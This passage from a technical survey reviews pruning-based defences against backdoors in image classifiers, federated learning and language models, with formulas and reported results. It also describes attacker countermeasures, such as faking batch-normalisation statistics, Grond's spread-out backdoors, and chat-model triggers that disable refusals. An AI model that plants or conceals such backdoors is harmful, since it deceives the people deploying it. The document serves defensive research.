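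$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)+\rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat{\mu}_k,\hat{\sigma}_k^2)$$

where the hats mark the triggered images. The paper offers two ways to detect this, depending on what data the defender has.

The first is for someone who has the poisoned training set, for example a developer who downloaded a dataset and trained on it. They run the whole set through the network, rescale each neuron's values to a variance of one, and estimate the differential entropy

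$$h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$$

A bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. A mixture of two different bell curves must have less, so the defender prunes neurons whose entropy is far below the average for their layer.

The second is for someone who has only the finished network and a few clean images. Batch normalisation stores a mean $\tilde{\mu}_k$ and standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}_k$ from training, when poisoned images were in the mix. The defender measures the same quantities on clean images, calls them $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

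$$D_k=\log\frac{\tilde{\sigma}_k}{\sigma_k}+\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\tilde{\mu}_k)^2}{2\tilde{\sigma}_k^2}-\frac12$$

A neuron that ignores the trigger should have a divergence near zero. The defender prunes neurons whose divergence is far above the layer's average.

On CIFAR-10, the entropy criterion left attack success rates between 0.6% and 8.9% across seven attacks, and the divergence criterion left rates between 0.6% and 7.0%. Clean accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point. Ten clean images were enough for the divergence criterion against three of the attacks. Both criteria did worse on Tiny ImageNet against Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, and left success rates of 17% and 24%.

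### Two criteria applied to one layer

A hypothetical layer of four neurons shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. On clean images, the layer's two inputs are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trigger adds 4 to the first input and subtracts 3 from the second, and 10% of the training images contained it. The weights below include the batch normalisation's scaling.

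| Neuron | Weights | Weight norm | Change caused by trigger | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | +5 | 0.28 |
| R | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (1, 1) | 1.41 | +1 | 0.003 |

Q has a variance of 1 on clean images. During training, one image in ten raised Q's value by 5, so its stored mean is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and its stored variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25. Putting these into the formula gives a divergence of 0.28.

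Suppose the defender prunes neurons more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. A cutoff of three standard deviations would remove nothing here, because no value in a group of ten or fewer can exceed it. The weight criterion has a cutoff of 3.78 and removes P, which has the largest weights but doesn't respond to the trigger. The divergence criterion has a cutoff of 0.19 and removes Q, which responds to the trigger. A defender who used the weights would damage the network's ordinary behaviour and leave the backdoor in place.

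An example that favours the weight criterion is easy to build. If someone multiplies Q's output by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, Q's norm becomes 10 and the weight criterion selects it. An attacker who supplies the finished network can also defeat the divergence criterion by replacing the stored mean and variance with clean values and adjusting the normalisation's scale and shift to compensate. This makes every divergence zero without changing the network's answers. Divergence is therefore better suited to cases where an honest person trained on poisoned data, and even then a fair amount of the data must be poisoned. If 1% of the training images had contained the trigger instead of 10%, Q's divergence would be only 0.012.

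### Neurons that mislead the network when excited

Adversarial Feature Map Pruning tests neurons one at a time by altering images. Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, take a clean image $x$, add a little random noise to get $x'$, and then nudge every pixel in the direction that most changes the output of channel $i$:

$$x' \leftarrow x' + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x'}\big\lVert F_i(x)-F_i(x')\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

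The default $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. They run each altered image through the whole network and record whether it is still classified correctly. They do this for all the clean images, then rank the channels by the number of correct answers. Exciting a channel that detects the trigger should push images into the target class, so the channels with the fewest correct answers are suspected of carrying the backdoor. They set the weights of the lowest-ranked 1/64 of channels to zero and fine-tune the rest of the network.

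With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the average attack success rate over five attacks was 2.9%. Fine-tuning alone left it at 54%, so pruning accounted for much of the reduction. Huang and Bu also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network labels correctly, which was 87% on CIFAR-10. This measure matters because a triggered image can escape the target class and still get a wrong label. Against Blended on CIFAR-100, for example, the attack success rate fell to 0.4%, but the network classified only 40% of triggered images correctly, compared with 67% of clean ones.

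The share of channels to prune is fixed in advance, so the method will remove channels even from a network that has no backdoor. It also depends on fine-tuning to repair the damage. After treating a BadNets network, accuracy was 91.7% with 10% of the training data but 86.6% with 5%.

### Neurons that stand out after unlearning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that first damages the network on purpose. The defender changes all the network's weights to increase its loss on 500 clean images, and stops when accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Clean images don't activate the backdoor much, so it mostly survives. The damaged network then tends to assign every image to the attacker's target class, so the defender can identify that class.

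Next, they hold the damaged weights $\hat{\theta}$ fixed and give each filter a mask value between 0 and 1. They adjust the mask to recover as much accuracy as possible on the same clean images:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat{\theta}),\,y\big)$$

Filters whose mask values fall close to zero are suspected of carrying the backdoor. The defender removes them from the original, undamaged network.

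Li and colleagues found that the two steps must work at different levels of detail. If the recovery step could adjust individual weights, it would undo the damage and reveal nothing. It can't do that when it can adjust only one number per filter, and presumably the easiest way to regain accuracy is then to turn down the filters that push every image towards the target class.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the new method reduced the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average success rate of 14.3% in the same tests. The difference was largest for an attack that makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network, which succeeded 1.8% of the time after the new method and 74.8% of the time after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The new method also pruned fewer neurons, removing 41 from the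 BadNets network compared with 94 for Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

Increasing the clean data from 1% to 10% of the training set reduced clean accuracy to below 30% for two of the attacks, perhaps because more thorough unlearning led the method to prune clean neurons by mistake. Li and colleagues also report that the method works poorly when at most 1% of the training images are poisoned, and fails on small architectures such as EfficientNet.

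### Later tests of these methods

These results, published between 2021 and 2023, have not held up well. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) reran three of the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They gave defenders 5% of the training data, whereas the original results in the table below used 1% or, for channel Lipschitzness pruning, none. The table compares the attack success rates after pruning.

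| Method | BadNets, original | BadNets, 2025 | Blended, original | Blended, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 91.1% |
| Channel Lipschitzness | 1.4% | 33.1% | 1.9% | 30.5% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.3% | 89.1% |

In the same tests, channel Lipschitzness pruning reduced the WaNet network's clean accuracy to 10% and left the attack success rate at 100%, as happens when a network assigns every input to the target class. Fine-pruning had no effect on BadNets but cut Blended's attack success rate to 14%, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. These inconsistent results suggest that settings and training details matter about as much as the pruning criterion.

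Xu and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the stopping rule alone. They ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning against one attack and pruned as much as possible without losing more than two percentage points of clean accuracy. This removed the backdoor from 3 of 14 networks. When they pruned a fixed 20% of neurons, they removed it from 5 of 8 networks but destroyed 2 of the others. Researchers who have the trigger can look for a setting between these two. Li and colleagues, for example, say they tuned the competing defences for the best performance on each attack.

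The 288 test cases in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* support the same conclusion. With 100 clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 17% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 32% after Adversarial Feature Map Pruning and 81% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning had a median accuracy loss of zero, so they probably pruned too little. Neither this comparison nor the one by Iwahana and colleagues includes the entropy and divergence criteria, so it is unclear whether those would have worked better.

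### Newer criteria

The method that *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* proposes treats a backdoor neuron as one that a backdoor-only version of the network would need. It learns two masks together. One should leave a clean network, while its inverse should leave a network in which the backdoor still works but ordinary classification doesn't. Each neuron has a value $a$, which places it on the clean or the backdoor side, and a value $s$, which says how far both sides share it. The two masks are

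$$a' = g(a) + s\,g(1-a), \qquad \bar{a}' = g(1-a) + s\,g(a)$$

where $g$ is a steep curve that is close to 0 below one half and close to 1 above it. When $s$ is near 1, both masks keep the neuron. When $s$ is near 0, one mask keeps it and the other removes it. This drops an assumption that the earlier methods make, namely that every neuron belongs to one side or the other.

The defender has no triggered images, so the method makes substitutes by altering each clean image until the original network assigns it a new class and the inverse-masked network assigns it the same one. The inverse mask has removed neurons that ordinary classification needs, so the alteration has to work mainly through the remaining neurons, which should include those that carry the backdoor. The method then adjusts both masks so that the clean network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats the process.

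This method left the lowest median attack success rates of any pruning method in that comparison, but it also reduced clean accuracy the most. With two images per class, the median loss was 17.3%, compared with 3.2% for fine-pruning. With 100 per class, it was 6.5%, compared with 0.4%. In a small trial on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the method kept the attack success rate below 7% for BadNets but left it at 67% or more for Input-Aware.

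Iwahana and colleagues estimate the trigger-activated change more directly, in the last layer before classification. For each class $c$, they find the smallest single shift $v_c$ that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{v_c}\ \tfrac12\lVert v_c\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_c-w_j)^\top(v_c+\hat{x}_i)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\ne c$$

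Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the last layer's output for clean image $i$, and $w_j$ holds the final weights for class $j$. A backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class, so the shift for that class should be unusually small. In the BadNets network on CIFAR-10, it was 2.35 standard deviations below the average over all classes, while the next smallest shift was 0.44 below. The target class's shift also resembles the real trigger-activated change, neuron by neuron.

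Iwahana and colleagues used this estimate to fine-tune the network to classify clean images correctly even after the shift. This reduced the average attack success rate to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. They also tried using the estimate to choose neurons for pruning, but fine-tuning worked better. So even with a good estimate of which neurons respond to the trigger, pruning those neurons may not be the best way to use it. Their method assumes that the attacker has only one target class.

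Some work on language models measures how neurons react to the trigger itself. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) selects neurons whose activation on harmful requests rises sharply, or changes sign, when the trigger is present. This is close to the ideal definition, but the defender needs the trigger or a good reconstruction of it.

The table lists what each method needs. Its last column assumes that the defender's clean images cover every class. A client or node with images of only two classes could run most of these methods, but could not detect damage to the other classes. The server can run channel Lipschitzness pruning without data, but the method works poorly after federated averaging, when backdoor weights look much like ordinary ones.

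| Method | Quantity scored | Data needed | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-activated change | Change in output when the trigger appears | Images with the trigger | A researcher who planted the backdoor |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Errors caused by small changes to the neuron | About 500 clean images | A customer, client or node |
| Channel Lipschitzness | Size of the neuron's incoming weights | None | Anyone with the weights, including a server |
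| Entropy of pre-activations | Departure from a single bell curve | The poisoned training set | Whoever trained on a suspect dataset |
| Divergence of pre-activations | Gap between stored and clean statistics | 10 to 500 clean images, and batch normalisation | A customer, client or node |
| Adversarial Feature Map Pruning | Correct answers after exciting the channel | 5% to 10% of the training data | A customer with a large clean set |
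| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Mask value after unlearning and recovery | About 500 clean images | A customer, client or node |
| Invertible masks | Whether the clean or the backdoor network needs the neuron | 2 to 100 clean images per class | A customer, client or node |
| Smallest shift into each class (fine-tunes instead of pruning) | Estimated reaction to the trigger in the last hidden layer | 5% of the training data | A customer with a large clean set |

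## Can a backdoor be separated from ordinary behaviour?

All the methods above assume that one part of the network carries the backdoor, and that the network can work normally without that part. If a network has no such part, a better pruning score won't help.

### What separability means

Dunnett and colleagues write a pruned network as $m \odot \theta$, where $\theta$ holds the parameters and the mask $m$ multiplies them one by one. Let ASR and CA stand for attack success rate and clean accuracy. A backdoor is separable if there is a mask with

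$$\mathrm{ASR}(m\odot\theta)\le\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{CA}(m\odot\theta)\ge\mathrm{CA}(\theta)-\beta$$

for tolerances $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the defender can live with. The comparisons below use 10% and five percentage points.

The answer also depends on what the mask can remove. A mask over weights can do everything that a mask over neurons can, since it can delete all of a neuron's weights, but the reverse isn't true. Take the green-car trigger from Bagdasaryan and colleagues and a toy network whose last layer sees three neurons. Neuron $g$ equals 1 when something in the picture is green, $c$ equals 1 for a car and $b$ equals 1 for a bird; otherwise they are 0. The network picks the highest of three scores:

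$$\text{frog}=4g,\qquad \text{car}=5c,\qquad \text{bird}=3g+3c+5b$$

The network classifies frogs, ordinary cars and birds correctly. A green car scores 4 as a frog, 5 as a car and 6 as a bird, so the backdoor works. Removing $g$ stops the attack, but the network can no longer recognise frogs. Removing $c$ likewise leaves it unable to recognise cars, and removing $b$ leaves the attack in place. No mask over neurons separates this backdoor from ordinary behaviour. But deleting the single weight from $g$ to "bird" lowers the green car's bird score to 3, so the network classifies it as a car, and it still classifies the other inputs correctly.

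Pruning works as a defence only if a suitable mask exists, the defender can find it without the trigger, and the backdoor does not return afterwards. Most experiments measure the attack success rate only once, immediately after pruning, so they do not show whether the backdoor will return.

### Pruning with the trigger in hand

A researcher who has the trigger can test whether a suitable mask exists, separately from the question of how to find one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, ran this test on ten published attacks. They measured how much the trigger changed each neuron's activation (its trigger-activated change), set every neuron above a threshold to zero, and varied the threshold. For all ten attacks, some threshold gave a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy, so suitable masks do exist for ordinary backdoors in image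 classifiers.

The researchers then used the real trigger to test Grond, an attack of their own. The attacker controls the whole training process and aims to spread the backdoor over many neurons, so that no small group stands out. This time, removing the neurons that reacted most to the trigger reduced clean accuracy. The pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues had already put a backdoor into neurons that clean images use, but the defender there was looking for dormant neurons rather than ones that reacted to the trigger.

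A mask that removes the backdoor and preserves ordinary behaviour may still exist. Xu, Liu and colleagues ranked neurons individually, which covers only a tiny fraction of the $2^{512}$ possible masks for a layer of 512 neurons. The change that the trigger causes in a neuron is also an imperfect guide to whether that neuron carries the backdoor, and a mask over single weights might work where a mask over neurons fails. Still, a defender who doesn't have the trigger is unlikely to do better.

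Training older attacks in the same way also made several of them harder to remove by pruning. BadNets, Blended and three others kept noticeably higher success rates after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, while WaNet, Input-Aware and Bpp (which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image) gained little. Xu, Liu and colleagues suspect that an attack which barely changes the image needs a few strongly reacting neurons to work. That can't be a general rule, because Grond's own trigger is nearly invisible.

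### Pruning without the trigger

Xu, Liu and colleagues also tested four pruning defences, none of which uses the trigger, against twelve older attacks and Grond. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned in most cases. The middle column below gives the number of older attacks against which each defence met both tolerances.

| Defence | Older attacks removed, out of 12 | Grond's success rate afterwards |
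|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 4 | 99.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 8 | 94.0% |
| Channel Lipschitzness | 9 | 87.9% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 5 | 85.2% |

Ten of the twelve attacks failed against at least one defence, but no single defence stopped all ten. Fine-pruning left the BadNets backdoor with a 72% success rate, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning cut it to 1%, so a good mask existed that fine-pruning missed. A defender who ran all four methods would have four different networks, in many cases all reasonably accurate, and no direct way to tell which were safe.

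The two exceptions were Narcissus and Adap-Blend. Narcissus uses a trigger built from features of the target class, and its success rate never fell below 49%. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced Adap-Blend's success rate to 1.6%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%.

Grond's training works directly against the score that channel Lipschitzness pruning uses, so that defence's failure is unsurprising. The failure of the other three pruning defences is more worrying because they use different scores. Five defences based on fine-tuning also left attack success rates of at least 80%, so the problem isn't confined to pruning.

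Li and colleagues reported that low poisoning rates could make a backdoor harder to find with Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. With Grond, the poisoning rate made little difference. Its average success rate after the four pruning defences was 91.7% with 5% of images poisoned, 92.6% with 1% and 86.6% with 0.5% (250 images).

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested a natural feature as a trigger by pasting a picture of a car, 8 pixels square, onto training images. They tried four versions, varying the target class and whether the poisoned images kept their correct labels. Channel Lipschitzness pruning barely changed the attack's success rates, leaving them between 71% and 100%. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm, largely removed the backdoor, lowering the rates to between 7% and 31%.

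Pruning may have failed here because the networks apparently had the same specialised training as Grond, and not necessarily because the trigger was natural. A pasted picture of a car is also an addition to the image. A green car already in the scene is harder to deal with in principle, because the network may need to recognise "green" and "car" for its ordinary work, and the attacker only has to teach it a new response to the combination.

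*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* provides some evidence about when the search succeeds. Its method alters clean images to create substitutes for triggered ones. The larger the share of these substitutes classified as the attacker's target class after pruning, the lower the real attack success rate. This is consistent with pruning working when the method has found the actual backdoor and failing when it has found an unrelated weakness. The defender doesn't know the target class, so can't calculate this share. The method's results were also less consistent against Blended and against SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image.

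### Relearning after pruning

If the search succeeds, the attack success rate drops to nearly zero. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, investigated whether a network in this state has lost the backdoor or can quickly relearn it.

They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, then treated the networks with Adversarial Neuron Pruning or one of four defences based on fine-tuning. They then retrained each treated network for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. Most of these images were clean, and the number with triggers was less than 1% of the number used in the original attack. If the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, the retraining set would contain fewer than 25 triggered images.

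The experiment had two controls. One was a network that never had a backdoor, which shows how much a network can learn from so few triggered images. The other was "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. A real defender can't do this, but the control shows what thorough removal looks like.

After five epochs of poisoned training, the networks treated with Adversarial Neuron Pruning regained an attack success rate of about 82% on average. Those treated with FST, one of the strongest fine-tuning defences, regained about 85%. The clean networks barely learned the backdoor from the same training. With exact purification, the average success rate rose only from 1.3% to 2.2% for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. The fast recovery in the other networks therefore came from something the original attack had left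 behind.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network $W_0$ with those of the treated network $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

and measured the attack success rate as $t$ went from 1 back towards 0. With ordinary defences, the rate had climbed above 20% by the time the mixture was more than half backdoored network. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% at that point and remained low until the backdoored network made up over 80% of the mixture. Ordinary defences had stopped as soon as the backdoor ceased to work, close to weights where it still did.

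The formula is simple for pruning without fine-tuning, where $W_1=m\odot W_0$. Mixing then leaves every kept weight unchanged and multiplies the original value of every deleted weight by $1-t$, so the path back to the backdoor consists of gradually restoring the deleted weights. Applying the mask throughout later training would block that path, but the remaining neurons could still learn the trigger, and any lasting effects of the attacker's training on them might make this easier.

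Min and colleagues proposed a remedy called Path-Aware Minimization. It uses an existing method to reconstruct approximate triggered images, gives them their correct labels, and fine-tunes on these along with clean images. The unusual part is where it calculates the gradient. At every step, it moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to $W$:

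$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At the shifted point the backdoor is closer to working, so the gradient still pushes against it after it has stopped working at $W$ itself.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after this treatment and 4.6% after retraining on triggered images. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. Results were worse on Tiny ImageNet, where the average success rate after retraining was 7.5%, with 14.3% for SSBA, and the treatment lowered clean accuracy by almost five points. On CIFAR-10 the researchers also chose different values of $\rho$ for different attacks, which a defender couldn't do. But they report that results changed little once $\rho$ was above 0.3, and suggest raising it until clean accuracy falls to a preset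 minimum.

Relearning is a risk if training continues after pruning and the attacker can still contribute data or updates, as in federated learning. A few poisoned examples could then restore the backdoor. A customer who prunes a network and then only uses it gives the attacker no chance to retrain it.

Even without retraining, an attacker may be able to revive a backdoor by changing the trigger. Min and colleagues found that small alterations to triggered images raised the attack success rate on treated networks by 66 percentage points on average. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, studied the same problem and tried to measure how much of a backdoor survives a defence. They select the neurons that react most to the trigger in the backdoored network, then compare how those neurons respond to triggered images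 in the backdoored, defended and clean networks. For each layer they compute

$$\frac{S_{D,A}-S_{C,A}}{S_{A,A}-S_{C,A}}$$

where $S_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the defended and backdoored networks, $S_{C,A}$ is the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones, and $S_{A,A}$ is the backdoored network's similarity to itself. The average over layers is 0 for a clean network and 1 for one that still responds exactly as the backdoored one did. If the clean network's similarity is 0.30 and the defended network's is 0.86, the result is (0.86 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.8.

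Zhu and colleagues found high values in many defended networks whose attack success rates were close to zero. They then used full knowledge of the defended network's weights to alter the triggers slightly. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average attack success rate against networks defended with FT-SAM from 4% to 96%.

The same technique fooled clean ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 85% of the time and defended ones 94% of the time. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead almost any classifier, so most of the effect there need not involve a surviving backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet the gap was much wider, at 40% for clean networks and 71% for defended ones, which is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained. None of the six defences tested relied on pruning alone, so the retraining experiment is stronger evidence about pruning.

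### Transformers and language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small convolutional image classifiers. Language models are transformers, which have different parts to prune: attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which contain more conventional neurons. The task can also differ, because a chat model writes whole answers and the attacker may want to change its tone or stop it refusing harmful requests.

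*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six ways of pruning attention heads in BERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than those now usually called LLMs. The model was used to classify short film-review excerpts as positive or negative. One backdoor responded to a particular sentence structure and the other to a writing style, such as that of the Bible or poetry. The attack succeeds when the model labels a negative sentence with the trigger as positive.

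Their gradient-based method follows much the same reasoning as fine-pruning. It measures how strongly each head's weights affect the loss on clean text, removes the least important heads until accuracy would fall below 85%, and fine-tunes the rest. Attacks using the sentence-structure trigger then succeeded 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% after fine-tuning alone and 33.4% (with a standard deviation of nearly four points) after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning. For the style trigger, the success rate was 28.1% with the best pruning method and 28.2% with the higher learning rate. Chapagain and colleagues present pruning as a possible defence, but in these results it worked barely better than raising the learning rate.

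Perhaps they removed the wrong heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied heads whose attention changes when a trigger is present. Removing one type of these heads raised accuracy on triggered film reviews by 22 percentage points, so attention heads carry at least part of some backdoors. But this was a study of how backdoors work, and a defender without the trigger couldn't have selected the heads in the same way.

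*ToxScreen* tested pruning on chat models without trying to target the backdoor. Removing half the attention heads lowered the success rate of backdoors that stop refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers lowered it to 7%. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter. For backdoors that make answers negative in tone, the same amount of pruning lowered the success rate from 46% to 26%, with a similar drop in MMLU score. With 90% removed, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models were by then guessing on MMLU.

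None of these results meets the tolerances set out above, even for backdoors that stop refusals. They show which behaviour breaks first under crude pruning, and a more selective mask might do much better.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more selective method. It first searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then finds the neurons that respond unusually to that string, about 0.1% of the total, and multiplies their weights by a small factor. Across four attacks on five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%. Three older pruning methods left it at 30% to 32%. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the new method reduced it from 57% to 7%.

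This is the best evidence so far that a defender can find a small, removable set of neurons in a language model. The defender may not need the exact trigger. In one model whose trigger was the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the word "OpenAI" alone worked 64% of the time, compared with 66% for the whole phrase.

However, the experiment helped the defender by accepting a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, a threshold that requires knowing how well the original works. When the damping factor was close to zero, which amounts to true pruning, the models' coding and conversation scores fell sharply. With a factor of 0.1, the scores hardly changed and the backdoors still mostly failed. The damped neurons evidently also contributed to the models' ordinary behaviour.

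It is also unclear what the method removes. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the planted triggers. In *ToxScreen*'s tests, gradient-based searches also never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Damping the neurons that respond to such strings may simply make the model refuse more reliably. That would stop all four attacks in the experiment, because each works by switching off refusals, but it would not stop a backdoor that changes the tone of harmless answers.

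## Letting clients vote on which neurons to prune

A federated server has no clean images, so it can't rank neurons by activation as fine-pruning does. In 2020, Wu and colleagues proposed that each client measure neuron activations on its own data and send the server only its vote on which neurons to prune. A revised version followed as *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) lists the method as the first backdoor defence for federated learning that repairs the global model after aggregation.

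### From local activations to one pruning order

The method starts once training has finished. Like fine-pruning, it works on the last convolutional layer and looks for neurons with low average activation.

1. The server sends the finished model to every client.
2. Each client $c$ runs its own training images through the model and records the average activation of every neuron $k$.
3. The client converts these averages into a ranking or a set of votes, and sends that to the server.
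4. The server combines the replies into one pruning order.
5. It removes neurons in that order, checks accuracy on a small validation set as it goes, and stops when accuracy has fallen too far.

Clients send rankings of their neurons instead of average activations, because the activations might reveal something about their data. A dishonest client could also report enormous activations and dominate the result, as in the scaling attack on model updates. With rankings, it can at most put a neuron at the top or bottom of the list.

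If there are $N$ clients and $P$ neurons, and client $c$ gives neuron $k$ the rank $R_{k,c}$, the server computes the mean rank

$$R_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}R_{k,c},\qquad R_{k,c}\in\{1,\dots,P\}$$

Both versions of the paper are ambiguous about which end of the ranking to prune. In the 2020 text, clients rank neurons in ascending order of activation, but the server prunes in decreasing order of rank, which taken literally would remove the most active neurons first. In the 2022 text, clients rank neurons in decreasing order of activation, but the diagram gives rank 1 to the neuron with the lowest activation. In this report, rank 1 means the most dormant neuron and the server prunes the neurons with the lowest mean ranks first, because only this reading fits the method's purpose.

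In the voting version, the server first announces a pruning rate $p$. Each client votes 0 (prune) for that share of the neurons, choosing those with the lowest activations, and 1 (keep) for the rest. The server computes

$$V_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}V_{k,c},\qquad V_{k,c}\in\{0,1\}$$

and prunes the neurons with the lowest values first. Wu and colleagues call this majority voting, but there is no fixed threshold at one half. As with rankings, validation accuracy decides when to stop.

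In the following invented example, three honest clients and one attacker rank five neurons. Neuron B carries the backdoor, so the attacker gives it the highest rank. The pruning rate for the votes is 40%, so each client votes to prune its two lowest-ranked neurons.

| Neuron | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Attacker | Mean rank | Share of votes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
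| B (backdoor) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 | 1.00 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 | 1.00 |

Without the attacker, B would have a mean rank of 1.33 and the server would prune it first. The attacker's ranking moves B to second place, behind A. With votes, A and B tie for first. With either method, the server removes the backdoor as long as it can prune two neurons without losing too much accuracy.

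A server without a validation set can send the pruning order back to the clients and ask them how accurate the model is on their own data at each stage. This takes another round of communication and gives attackers another chance to lie. Voting may also take extra rounds because the server has to choose $p$ without knowing the best value, although rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the experiments.

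Votes take far less data to send than model weights. One client's votes on a layer of 512 neurons take up 64 bytes, while the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 take up about 44 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

### Results of pruning alone

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST with ten clients, each holding images of only three digits. The pruned layer had 50 neurons. They trained backdoors for 18 pairs of labels, nine to make the model classify triggered 9s as another digit and nine to make it classify triggered images of another digit as 9. Before pruning, the attack success rate, which counts only triggered images of the victim digit, was at least 99.6% for every pair.

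Pruning by ranking brought the attack success rate below 10% for 5 of the 18 pairs, and pruning by votes did so for 7. The rate was at most 6.7% in these cases and at least 97% in all the others.

Voting's lead of seven to five is weak evidence that it is better, because the two methods differed on only two pairs. For the backdoor that turned 9s into 4s, the success rate was 100% after ranking removed 34 neurons and 0.5% after voting removed 35. For the backdoor that turned 1s into 9s, both methods removed 38 neurons, but the success rate was 99.9% after ranking and 0.3% after voting. The outcome evidently depended on a small difference in which neurons each method pruned.

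Wu and colleagues say the failures occur because ordinary images and the backdoor sometimes use the same neurons. They followed two of the attacks as pruning progressed. In both cases, the server could remove more than 30 neurons without affecting clean accuracy or the attack. With further pruning, the backdoor that turned 9s into 2s failed before clean accuracy fell, so the server removed the backdoor successfully. With the backdoor that turned 9s into 0s, clean accuracy fell first and the server had to stop pruning.

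The choice of labels may affect this overlap. To have a 9 classified as a 0, the trigger must raise the score for 0, and the network may do that through neurons that already respond to real 0s. For another target digit, it may be easier to train spare neurons. But Wu and colleagues did not measure which neurons the two tasks shared, and other results in the same paper show that labels can't be the whole explanation.

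A separate experiment varied the number of pixels in the trigger while keeping the labels fixed, with 9s to be classified as 1s. Pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% for a trigger of nine pixels, but left it at 96.9% or higher for triggers of one, three, five and seven pixels. In the experiment with 18 label pairs, pruning had removed the backdoor for this pair. The effect of pruning therefore depends on the trigger and the number of neurons pruned, as well as on the labels. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of the variation may also come from chance differences between training runs.

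### Zeroing extreme weights and fine-tuning

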